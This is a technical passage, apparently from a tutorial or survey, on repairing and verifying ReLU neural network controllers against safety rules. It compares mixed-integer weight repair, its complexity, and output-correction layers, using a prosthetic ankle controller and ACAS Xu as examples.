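A repair needs a separate copy of part of the network for every sample, because a ReLU may be on for one sample and off for another. Repairing the ankle controller's last hidden layer with 150 samples takes 4,800 binary variables for the ReLUs and at most 150 for the conditional rule, compared with 96 for verifying the whole controller.

These counts are for the problem before bounds settle any of the ReLUs. They rise if engineers repair an earlier layer, since every ReLU from that layer onward then depends on the unknown weights. The table shows the number of binary variables for the ReLUs alone in networks with three hidden layers:

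| Repaired layer | 32 ReLUs per layer, 150 samples | 256 ReLUs per layer, 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer | 0 | 0 |
| Third hidden layer | 4,800 | 256,000 |
| Second hidden layer | 9,600 | 512,000 |
| First hidden layer | 14,400 | 768,000 |

Majd and colleagues (2021) observed that Gurobi found solutions faster for later hidden layers. Their constraints add one integer variable per ReLU per sample, so the number of integer variables grows linearly with each step back, not by 2^l as they wrote.

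Fang and Serra (2026) explain in *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks* that a solver may have to explore as many as 2^N branch-and-bound nodes for N ReLUs. With 4,800 binary variables, that number has 1,445 digits.

Solvers can finish such problems because many of the cases are impossible. In Fang and Serra's example, five ReLUs in one layer have 32 combinations of on and off, but with two inputs at most 16 can occur. Some combinations are also impossible in a repair. Suppose a node computes wh + c, with w and c unknown, and three samples have h = 1, 2 and 3. A straight line crosses zero at most once, so the node can't be on for the first and last samples and off for the middle one, or the reverse. That leaves six of the eight combinations. With 150 such samples, only 300 of the 2^150 combinations would be possible. A node in the ankle controller's last hidden layer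 has 33 unknowns instead of two, so far more combinations are possible.

### Several rules at once

Suppose engineers impose three rules, each a clause with four disjuncts. Combining them in DNF gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 alternatives, or 64 binary variables per sample if each alternative has its own. Keeping the clauses separate, with one binary variable per disjunct, takes only 12 per sample. A fourth rule of the same size raises the DNF total to 256 and the separate-clause total to 16.

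Auxiliary binary variables also avoid the many clauses that a single rule can produce when each of its alternatives contains several inequalities. Setting a variable to 1 enforces all the inequalities of one alternative, and at least one variable must be 1. A rule with three alternatives of four inequalities each then needs three binary variables and 13 constraints instead of 64 clauses.

The shorter encoding still leaves all 64 combinations of disjuncts in the three-rule example, and in the worst case a solver has to compare them all. But the solver can often discard many at once. If enforcing one disjunct of the first rule already makes the loss too high, the solver can skip all 16 combinations that include that disjunct.

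### What the hardness results mean

Complexity theory describes how the difficulty of a problem's worst cases grows with their size. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class. Unless P = NP, which most researchers doubt, no algorithm solves every case of such a problem in polynomial time.

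Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that searching for a counterexample in a ReLU network is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found gaps in the proof and repaired them. The original proof used the counterexample itself as the certificate, without showing that its numbers could always be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which ReLUs are on. Fixing these makes the network linear, so a linear program can find the counterexample.

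The proof also shows that the search takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded. But the problem is still NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

Verification means checking that no counterexample exists. It is therefore co-NP-complete, which means that there is a short certificate whenever the network breaks the rule. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, studied rules that describe a network's behaviour over large parts of its input space. Checking whether a ReLU network obeys them is co-NP-complete for all four kinds of rule in the study. For three of the four, even checking whether the rules contradict one another is co-NP-hard.

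Repair for all inputs adds another layer to the question: are there weights such that, for every input, the rule holds? Wurm's paper from September 2026, *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, places two versions of this problem, both with a limit on how many weights may change:

- If the changed weights must come from a finite grid, the problem is in Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP and co-NP. A computer that could guess the right weights would still have to solve a verification problem to check them.
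- If the weights can be arbitrary real numbers, the problem is in ∃∀ℝ. This class contains questions of the form "are there real numbers such that, for all other real numbers, these polynomial conditions hold?"

Wurm proves that each version of the repair problem belongs to its complexity class, but only conjectures that it is among the hardest problems in that class. Repair could therefore be easier than those problems.

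Arbitrary weights make verification harder because the network multiplies them by values that are also unknown. Wurm demonstrates this with networks that have no ReLUs, which can be verified with a linear program when the weights are fixed. If each weight may vary within a small tolerance, deciding whether some combination of weights and input produces a forbidden output is ∃ℝ-complete, meaning it is equivalent in difficulty to solving polynomial equations and inequalities in real numbers. This remains true even if the tolerances shrink as the network grows. The proof requires some weights to be used in two places, as in a convolutional network. Whether the result holds when each weight is used once, as in the ankle controller, is an open question.

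Training has the same difficulty, even though it involves a finite list of data points. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow, 2021) proved this for specially constructed architectures, and *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) extended the result to ordinary networks with two inputs, one hidden layer of ReLUs and two outputs. In some cases, every set of weights that fits the data exactly includes irrational numbers. Bertschinger and colleagues note that standard solvers handle many NP-complete problems well in practice, but no comparable general-purpose tools exist for ∃ℝ-complete ones.

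Single-layer repair at a finite set of samples avoids both difficulties. The rule has to hold only at the listed samples, so the repair problem contains no verification problem. Only one layer changes, so no constraint multiplies two unknown weights. Once we know which ReLUs are on at each sample and which side of the forbidden range each output is on, the remaining problem is a convex quadratic program. For the ankle repair, a list of 4,950 zeros and ones is enough to check that a repair with a given objective exists. The problem is therefore in NP, like the search for a counterexample, and a standard mixed-integer solver can handle it.

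*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* simplifies the problem further by giving the network two sets of weights. One set determines which ReLUs are on, and the other computes the values. The repair changes only the second set, so the on/off states are known in advance and one layer can be repaired at chosen points by solving a linear program. Changing only one set also means that the values on the two sides of a switching point no longer have to match, so the repaired network's output can jump there.

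### How long larger repairs took

Majd and colleagues tested their method on a larger prosthesis network with 256 ReLUs in each hidden layer, using 1,000 repair samples. The rule in this test limited how fast the ankle angle may change and contained no "or". They stopped Gurobi after 10 hours and kept the best solution it had found. The repaired network satisfied the rule at all the test samples that had previously broken it, with a mean absolute error of 0.62. For the original network with 32 ReLUs per layer, the same kind of repair took about two minutes on average and gave an error of 0.5. They did not report testing the conditional rule on the larger network.

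Another experiment repaired only part of a layer in a network with 64 ReLUs per hidden layer. Repairing the full layer took six hours and reached an objective of 40.29. The partial repairs used 35 random selections of ten neurons from the same layer. For each selection, the solver had 30 minutes and could change only those ten neurons' weights. Some selections were infeasible, meaning that no change to those weights could satisfy the rule.

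Repairing one set of ten neurons achieved an objective of 42.99 in 30 minutes, only 7% above the full repair. But the team had found these neurons by solving the full repair with an extra penalty on the total change in the weights, which tends to leave most weights unchanged. Comparing 30 minutes with six hours therefore leaves out the time spent finding the neurons. Random selection avoids that step, but 35 half-hour attempts take 17.5 hours if run one after another.

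### Savings that exclude no repair

The first step, which sacrifices nothing, is to check conditions on known inputs before the solver starts. With all four disjuncts at each of 150 samples, the ankle rule would need 600 binary variables. If only 40 samples meet the condition, checking the thigh angles beforehand reduces this to 40.

The next step is to tighten the bounds on the ReLUs' inputs, starting with interval arithmetic. Linear programs give tighter bounds, but each ReLU needs two of them, so verifying the ankle controller takes 192. Mixed-integer programs can give exact bounds, but *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) reports that computing them soon takes more effort than it saves. Fang and Serra warn that finding the smallest possible big-M constants becomes as computationally demanding as solving the whole problem.

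How much effort to spend on tightening bounds depends on the time available. In the verification tests of *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2024), fast methods solved more problems under short time limits, while slower methods with tighter bounds did better under long ones. *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (2024) suggests using tight methods in the early layers and faster ones in the deeper layers. It found that, for a controller running over several time steps, only exact bounds shrank from step to step, as they should when a controller brings a system back to its target. *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks* (2023) also relates the choice of method to the network's structure and training.

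Most of this advice is about verification. In a repair, the inputs to the repaired layer are known, so interval arithmetic gives exact bounds at that layer if each weight has its own permitted range. Linear programs can tighten these bounds only by including other information, such as a limit on the output. Narrowing the permitted ranges would also tighten the bounds, but it could exclude the best repair, or every repair.

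The third step is to drop the binary variable of every ReLU that these bounds show is always on or always off. In a repair, each sample needs a separate check. If the bounds are valid, dropping these variables excludes no solutions.

For verification, *SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026) shows how to eliminate some of the binary variables that bounds can't remove. Suppose we want the minimum of y = r1 - r2, where r1 and r2 are ReLU outputs and z1 is the input to the first ReLU. The solver will make r1 as small as the constraints r1 ≥ 0 and r1 ≥ z1 allow, which is its correct value. Only r2 needs a binary variable, because the solver would otherwise make it too large.

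The encoding halves the number of binary variables in the last hidden layer if half the weights leading to the output are positive and half are negative. For the ankle controller, the total would fall from 96 to 80. Xu and colleagues prove that the earlier layers can't be reduced in the same way unless P = NP. Their verifier still applies the reduction to each earlier layer by treating it as the last one while computing bounds for the next. Compared with a standard MILP, the encoding alone reduced verification time by up to 34.4%.

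The ankle rule suits this technique because the output has to stay on one side of the forbidden range throughout the box. A verifier therefore needs only the output's maximum and minimum, which it can calculate separately. A repair can't use the same shortcut, because the squared loss penalises outputs that are too high or too low, so an error in either direction might lower the loss.

### Savings that give something up

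If the problem is still too large, we can use fewer samples. Each sample in the ankle repair adds at most 33 binary variables, so halving the number of samples halves the total. However, the repair no longer guarantees the rule at any input we remove that the rule covers, and removing ordinary training samples makes the repair more likely to change the network's behaviour there.

One compromise is to start with a few samples and add counterexamples from a verifier, as in the repair loop described earlier. This keeps the first problems small but requires solving a series of problems. In 2021, Majd and colleagues identified better sampling as future work, partly because it could reduce the number of integer variables.

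Repairing only part of a layer also makes the problem smaller. Repairing ten neurons instead of all 32 in the ankle controller's last hidden layer reduces the number of binary variables for the ReLUs from 4,800 to 1,500. In the second hidden layer, the number falls only from 9,600 to 6,300, because all 32 ReLUs in the last hidden layer still depend on the changes. But the solver can change fewer weights, so the repair may fit the data less well or fail altogether. If it fails, repairing a different set of neurons or the full layer may still work. Majd and colleagues suggest choosing the neurons in advance by adapting methods for pruning networks.

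We could also restrict the problem by holding some ReLUs in their original on or off states, even though the bounds would allow them to switch. If we did this for every ReLU, only the binary variables for the rule would remain. Any solution would still be a valid repair, because the constraints would keep each ReLU in its assigned state. However, the best repair might require some of them to switch.

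The last option is to stop the solver early. Once it has found a feasible solution, stopping affects only how well the network preserves its former behaviour. Branch and bound also gives a limit on how much better another solution could be. If the best solution so far has an objective of 42 and the solver has proved that none can be below 40, waiting longer could lower the objective by at most 2. If the solver hasn't found a feasible solution, stopping gives no repair and leaves it unknown whether one exists.

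Engineers who haven't yet settled on a network can also shorten solving times by training a smaller one. Fang and Serra trained 1,900 networks, with two hidden layers of 10 to 1,000 neurons each, to predict revenue from advertising. They removed up to 90% of the weights from some networks, briefly retrained those, and used every network in an optimisation problem. The most accurate networks were ones with many of their weights removed. Among the networks with the best accuracy for their size, solving times rose steadily with size, while the improvement in the resulting decisions became small.

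In these problems, the weights were fixed and the inputs were unknown, as in verification. Removing weights should help less in a repair, where the number of binary variables depends on the number of ReLUs and samples. A network with fewer ReLUs reduces the computation needed for both verification and repair, but engineers have to train and test it again, and it may be less accurate.

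## Enforcing the rule by correcting outputs or patching the network

If weight repair takes too long, or a guarantee that covers only a few hundred samples isn't enough, engineers can keep the trained weights and add a final layer that corrects any output that breaks the rule, or a patch that changes the network's behaviour only where it goes wrong. Many of these methods require the permitted outputs to form a single convex set. If the rule's consequence contains an "or", engineers either can't use those methods or must choose one of the alternatives to enforce.

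### Reordering a classifier's scores

The self-correcting layer of Leino and colleagues handles rules whose consequences compare scores with one another. It receives the network's input and its scores, and returns the scores unchanged if they obey every rule. Otherwise it takes five steps:

1. Evaluate each rule's condition on the input. The input is known, so the condition can be anything that a program can decide.
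2. Collect the consequences of the rules whose conditions hold, and write them together in DNF. Each alternative is then a list of comparisons, such as "y2 < y0".
3. Put the alternatives that allow the highest score to stay highest at the front of the queue.
4. Take the first consistent alternative, meaning one whose arrows from higher to lower scores don't form a loop.
5. Rank the advisories in an order that follows the arrows, with the original favourite first if possible. Then give the largest of the original numbers to the first advisory, the second largest to the next, and so on.

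The scores 100, 900, 300, 140 and 500 break φ2, because clear of conflict (y0) has the lowest score. Suppose the layer chooses the alternative y2 < y0. There is one arrow, from y0 to y2, and so no loop. The advisories originally rank y1, y4, y2, y3, y0. Moving y0 to just above y2 gives y1, y4, y0, y2, y3, and the layer hands out 900, 500, 300, 140 and 100 in that order:

| | y0 | y1 | y2 | y3 | y4 |
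|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 900 | 300 | 140 | 500 |
| After | 300 | 900 | 140 | 100 | 500 |

Clear of conflict no longer has the lowest score, and the advice is still weak left. The alternative y3 < y0 would have changed the scores less, because swapping 100 and 140 would satisfy it.

Reordering the outputs works because these rules concern only their order. Nine of the ten ACAS Xu rules have this form. The tenth compares the clear-of-conflict score with a constant, which the layer can't handle. The layer can't handle the ankle rule either, because that rule compares an output with 1 and 3.

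The layer guarantees that the output satisfies the rules at every input where they don't contradict one another. It also keeps the network's top choice whenever the rules permit it, so if the right answer is always permitted, the layer never turns a right answer into a wrong one. When the top choice has to change, the layer doesn't guarantee which permitted choice replaces it. For example, if a network scores "clear of conflict" highest in a head-on encounter, the layer must put a turn above it, but not necessarily the turn with the next-highest score.

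Leino and colleagues tested the layer on all 45 ACAS Xu networks. It made all 36 unsafe networks safe, with an accuracy of 100.0%. ART, which penalises unsafe outputs during training, also made all 36 safe, but with an accuracy of 94.4%. The correction added 0.26 milliseconds per input on a graphics processor, which made each prediction up to eight times slower.

These accuracy figures measure agreement with the original networks, because the training data isn't public. The test used 5,000 random inputs per network and counted the original network's advice as correct, so the original networks automatically scored 100%. The layer's score shows only that it never changed the top advisory on these inputs, and ART's score shows how often its networks disagreed with the unsafe originals. Correcting a violation of the weak-left rule always changes the advice and would have lowered the layer's score,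 but no test input produced such a violation.

The layer's running time doesn't depend on the size of the network. It took 0.82 milliseconds for an image classifier with about 24 million parameters and 100 classes. The rule required the five highest scores to belong to the same group of related classes, and the original network broke it on about 98% of inputs. In tests with random rules, adding more rules or more alternatives had little effect on the running time, because the layer can stop at the first consistent alternative.

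### Moving an output to the nearest permitted value

*Beyond the Convexity Assumption* (Stoian and Giunchiglia, 2025) presents the Disjunctive Refinement Layer, which does accept fixed thresholds. The layer takes any list of clauses, so it can enforce any if-then-else rule built from linear inequalities. Stoian and Giunchiglia designed it for networks that generate artificial tables of data, in which a row may contradict known facts. For example, one of their rules sets a minimum price for houses in certain postcodes.

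With one variable, the only limits that matter in each clause are the largest number in its "at most" disjuncts and the smallest in its "at least" disjuncts. If a value breaks a clause, the layer finds the closest limit on each side of it that satisfies *all* the clauses. It then moves the value to the nearer limit, or to the upper one if they are equally near.

For the ankle rule with the thigh at -1, the limits are 1 and 3:

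| Network's output | Corrected output |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1.8 | 1 |
| 1.99 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 2.4 | 3 |

The corrected angle always obeys the rule, and no permitted angle is closer to the original. But the command jumps by 2 degrees when the network's output reaches 2. If the output hovered around 2, the command could flip between 1 and 3 at every reading, up to 100 times a second.

The jump is unavoidable because the layer must leave 1 and 3 unchanged, and a continuous layer that did so would also output values in the forbidden range between them.

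Adding a rate limit to the clauses stops the flipping. Suppose the previous command was 1 degree and the angle may change by at most 1.5 degrees per step, so the new angle must be between -0.5 and 2.5. If the network outputs 2.4, the layer returns 1, because 3 is too far from the previous command and 2.5 is inside the forbidden box. The ankle then stays on the lower side until the thigh leaves the range.

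### Making sure a permitted value remains

With several variables, the layer sets them one at a time in a fixed order, without revising earlier ones. Each value it chooses must leave permitted values for the later variables. The layer ensures this by eliminating the variables from the clauses in advance, starting with the last.

In an example from Stoian and Giunchiglia, x5 must be at least x1 and at most x4, and if it is greater than x2, it must be at least x3. This gives three clauses:

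- x5 ≥ x1
- x5 ≤ x2, or x5 ≥ x3
- x5 ≤ x4

To eliminate x5, we combine its lower limits with its upper limits. The first and third clauses give x1 ≤ x4. By the first clause, x5 can be at most x2 only if x1 ≤ x2, so the second clause becomes "x1 ≤ x2, or x5 ≥ x3". Combining this with the third clause gives "x1 ≤ x2, or x3 ≤ x4". A permitted x5 exists exactly when both of the new clauses hold:

- x1 ≤ x4
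- x1 ≤ x2, or x3 ≤ x4

Suppose a network generates the row 4, 2, 9, 7, 7. The first four values require x5 to be between 4 and 7, and also either at most 2 or at least 9, which is impossible. The layer keeps 4, 2 and 9. The second new clause then requires x4 to be at least 9, so the layer raises it from 7 to 9. x5 must then also be 9, which makes the corrected row 4, 2, 9, 9, 9.

The layer changes each variable in turn by the smallest amount possible given the values already set, so the result depends on the variable order the user chooses. Here the result isn't the nearest permitted row, because lowering x3 from 9 to 7 would have been enough.

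The same three clauses describe the ankle with a rate limit. Let x5 be the new angle, x2 = 1 and x3 = 3. If the angle may change by at most 0.5 degrees from its previous value p, then x1 = p - 0.5 and x4 = p + 0.5. The second new clause becomes

> p ≤ 1.5, or p ≥ 2.5.

If the thigh enters the range while the ankle is at 2 degrees, no command can obey both rules. A controller's layer can't change the previous angle, so a leftover clause like this one means the rules conflict, and the engineers must resolve the conflict before anyone uses the device.

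Elimination can greatly increase the number of clauses. If ten clauses limit a variable only from below and another ten limit it only from above, combining them replaces these 20 clauses with 100, and eliminating the next variable can multiply the number again. In the worst case, the number grows faster than any polynomial. The layer performs elimination only once, before training, and a controller with one output needs only one elimination.

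Stoian and Giunchiglia tested the layer with five generators on five datasets. Without it, more than half the rows broke a rule in 13 of the 25 combinations of generator and dataset, and on the house-price data, every row from every generator broke a rule. With the layer, no rows broke a rule. With an earlier layer, which accepted only linear inequalities joined by "and", more than half the rows still broke a rule in five combinations.

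They also trained classifiers on the generated data and tested them on real data, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and missed cases. Adding the layer improved the score in 19 of 20 comparisons, with the largest rise from 0.039 to 0.253. The new layer led to a higher score than the earlier one in only 13 of 20 comparisons. It added 0.04 to 0.08 seconds per 1,000 rows. These results are good evidence that the layer is fast and that its corrections can improve generated data, but table rows, unlike motor commands, don't have to follow smoothly from one another.

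### Projecting onto a convex set

Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, use a simpler correction for rules that keep each quantity within one range. For a single output y with limits l and u, the layer returns

> y + max(0, l - y) - max(0, y - u),

which moves y to the nearest limit if it is out of range. The range can also apply to a weighted sum of outputs, and both the weights and the limits may depend on the input. For example, if the rule is y0 ≥ x · y1 and the outputs at x = 1 are 3 and 5, the layer changes them to 4 and 4.

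With several such ranges, the layer corrects the broken ones by moving the output parallel to the boundaries of the others, so it doesn't break a limit that already held. This requires the weighted sums to be independent of one another, so there can't be more sums than outputs. Min and Azizan prove that a large enough network with this layer can still approximate any continuous function that obeys the rule, as long as the weights in the rule vary continuously with the input.

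The layer can easily enforce a limit that depends on the input. In the simplified ankle rule with an "else", the upper limit is 1 when the thigh value is between -2 and -0.5, and 24 otherwise. The layer looks up the limit and applies it, although the corrected output can jump where the limit changes.

The consequence "at most 1 or at least 3" doesn't fit in a single range because it excludes the values between 1 and 3. An engineer could choose a side based on the input, such as the lower side when the thigh swings forward and the upper side when it swings back, but the output could then jump where the thigh changes direction. Min and Azizan also describe a version for any convex set, which solves an optimisation problem for each input, but it can't represent the gap either.

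An advantage of this approach is that the network trains with the layer in place, so it learns to work with the corrections. In one experiment, a simulated vehicle had to avoid two elliptical obstacles under barrier rules like the one for the mobile robot. HardNet never broke the rules, and its average penalty, which combined distance from the target with control effort, was 519. A conventional safety filter, which at each step makes the smallest change to an existing controller's command that satisfies the rules, also obeyed them, but its average penalty was 948. A plain network had an average penalty of only 422, but it broke the rules.

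In Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, the method extends to nonlinear limits. It replaces each limit with a linear approximation at the current output, takes a damped step towards satisfying it, and repeats. This makes it possible to write the ankle's "or" as a single nonlinear inequality:

> (y - 1)(y - 3) ≥ 0.

The product is negative only between 1 and 3. With the damping constant of 0.3 from the paper's experiment, an output of 1.8 moves to 0.965 in one step, which is permitted. An output of 2.01 takes three steps, moving to 2.08, 2.55 and then 3.06, which is also permitted. But an output of exactly 2 never moves, because the slope of the product is 0 there. The gradient penalty discussed earlier has the same flat spot. The paper's convergence proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the slope of the total violation is never 0 where a rule is broken.

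The Disjunctive Refinement Layer jumps at 2, and HardNet++ stalls there. But an output is unlikely to be exactly 2, and with enough steps HardNet++ moves even nearby outputs away from it, so it has almost the same jump.

Goertzen and colleagues tested the method on planning a ten-step route around an ellipse, with 500 correction steps per plan. Over 100 starting positions, the routes' objective values were on average 1.4% worse than those from a standard solver. The worst route fell 0.006 short of the obstacle constraint's minimum value of 1. The largest error in the equations of motion was 0.058. An engineer would need a margin around the obstacle to absorb such errors.

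### Patching one linear region

REASSURE, the method from *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, changes a network only near an input known to break the rule. A ReLU network is linear in any region where the same ReLUs are on, and REASSURE repairs the whole region that contains that input. It first finds a linear function p that, when added to the network's output, makes the rule hold everywhere in the region with the smallest maximum change. It then builds a small support network that outputs 1 inside the region and falls quickly to 0 outside, and uses this to switch p on and off.

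The paper's example is the network

> y = max(0, x1 + 2x2 - 1) + max(0, 2x1 - x2),

with both inputs between 0 and 1 and a required output between 0 and 2. At (0.9, 0.9), the output is 2.6. Both ReLUs are on there, so y = 3x1 + x2 - 1 throughout the region, and the output reaches 3 at (1, 1).

The published patch, -0.5x1 - 0.5x2, lowers the maximum to 2, but it also lowers the output at (0.2, 0.4) from 0 to -0.3, which breaks the lower limit. The patch p = 0.25 - 1.25x1 satisfies both limits, and its largest change is 1, the same as the published patch's. It reduces the output at (0.9, 0.9) to 1.725. At (0.3, 0.9), where the second ReLU is off, the support network outputs 0, so the original output of 1.1 does not change.

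REASSURE finds p by solving a linear program. Checking the rule at every corner of the region would be enough, but a region can have a huge number of corners (a box with 40 inputs has about a trillion). REASSURE avoids listing them by using linear programming duality, as ProF does.

The permitted outputs must form one convex set. Those of the ankle rule do not, which is consistent with Majd and colleagues' finding that REASSURE could not repair a network to satisfy it. For a single faulty region, we could solve the linear program once for each side of the forbidden range and keep the smaller patch. But regions that touch would have to use the same side, because the repaired network is continuous.

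A patch can also make a neighbouring region break a rule that it obeyed before, which REASSURE normally guarantees will not happen. Suppose the neighbour's outputs are at most 1 and the patch lifts the faulty region's outputs to at least 3. The patch fades out inside the neighbour, so some outputs there fall in the forbidden range between 1 and 3.

### Separating the switches from the values

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* gives the network one set of weights to determine which ReLUs are active and another to compute values, and changes only the second set. If only one layer is changed, the output at a given input therefore depends linearly on the changes.

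In the paper's example, a network outputs -0.5 at x = 0.5 and -1 at x = 1.5. The repair should bring the first output between -1 and -0.8, and the second between -0.2 and 0. If a and b are the changes to two first-layer weights and c is the change to a constant, the new outputs are

> -0.5 - 0.5a and -1 - 1.5a + 1.5b + c.

A linear program finds the solution with the smallest maximum change, which is 0.68. Setting a = 0.6 and b = c = 0.68 gives outputs of -0.8 and -0.2.

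As published, the method accepts only one convex set of outputs for each sample. Extending it to the ankle rule would be straightforward, since one binary variable per sample could choose the side. Because the states of the ReLUs are already known, 150 samples would need at most 150 binary variables, compared with up to 4,950 when NNRepLayer repairs the third hidden layer. The drawback is that the repaired network's output can jump.

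The method can also repair every point in a region, such as all the images on the line between a clear picture of a digit and a foggy one. To do this, it has to find every linear piece of the network within the region, which is practical only for regions with one or two dimensions. It is therefore impractical for the ankle rule, which covers a 40-dimensional box.

### Repairs that accept an "or"

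The published fairness repair method of Ma and colleagues already handles a disjunction, because each group of similar people may receive either answer. The method also extends to classifiers with more than two classes by giving each group one binary variable per class. Setting a variable to 1 requires the whole group to receive the corresponding class.

We could use the same idea for the weak-left rule. For each small box of encounters, the solver would choose either "clear of conflict" or "weak left", and the chosen advisory would need the best score throughout the box. This is stricter than the actual rule, which lets the best advisory change from one to the other within the box. Smaller boxes would reduce the difference but require more binary variables.

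Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin, in *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, instead retrain the whole network and accept rules built from any combination of linear inequalities. Their loop verifies the network, finds the nearest permitted output for each counterexample, adds the corrected pair and similar points to the training data, and trains again. In their example, an input of at most 0 must give an output of at most 0, but the network outputs 10 at x = -3. The loop adds the pair (-3, 0) and some permitted points around it. If the loop ends, the verifier has proved that the rule holds for all inputs.

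It may never end, however. For the ankle rule, similar counterexamples can get labels on opposite sides of the forbidden range, which is also a problem for fine-tuning. Zavatteri and colleagues argue that if some function obeys the rule, a big enough ReLU network will too. But they overlook rules that only a discontinuous function can obey, such as the earlier one that makes the ankle jump as the thigh angle rises above 0.

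### Choosing a method

The self-correcting layer is a very good choice for the ACAS Xu rules about the order of scores. It guarantees that the rules hold at every input, and a jump in the scores does little harm when the output is one of five advisories.

Both methods have drawbacks for the ankle rule. The Disjunctive Refinement Layer guarantees the rule at every input, and adding a compatible rate limit prevents sudden movements, but the command may then stay on the wrong side for part of a stride. Weight repair keeps the network continuous and accounts for the wearer's natural gait, but leaves some violations between samples. Engineers can also use both, repairing the network first so that the layer rarely has to correct its output.

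| Method | Where the rule holds | Continuous output? | Extra work at run time | Rules it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNRepLayer (weight repair) | At the repair samples | Yes | None | Linear inequalities in the output, joined by "or" |
| ProF (weight repair) | Throughout the set around each repair sample | Yes | None | The same answer throughout each set |
| Retraining and verification | At every input, if the loop ends | Yes | None | Any combination of linear inequalities |
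| REASSURE (patch) | Throughout each repaired linear region | Yes, but steep at the patch's edge | One small network per patch | One convex set of outputs |
| Two sets of weights | At chosen points, or throughout regions with one or two dimensions | No | Up to twice the computation | One convex set of outputs per point |
| Self-correcting layer | At every input where the rules are consistent | No | 0.26 ms for ACAS Xu | Comparisons between scores, joined by "and" and "or" |
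| Disjunctive Refinement Layer | At every input where the rules are consistent | No, if the permitted outputs have a gap | 0.04 to 0.08 ms per row, in batches of 1,000 | Any combination of linear inequalities |
| HardNet | At every input | Yes, if the weights and limits in the rule vary continuously | One formula | One range per quantity, which may depend on the input |
| HardNet++ | Approximately, under assumptions that the ankle rule breaks | Yes, for a fixed number of steps | Repeated corrections (500 in the test) | Smooth nonlinear limits |
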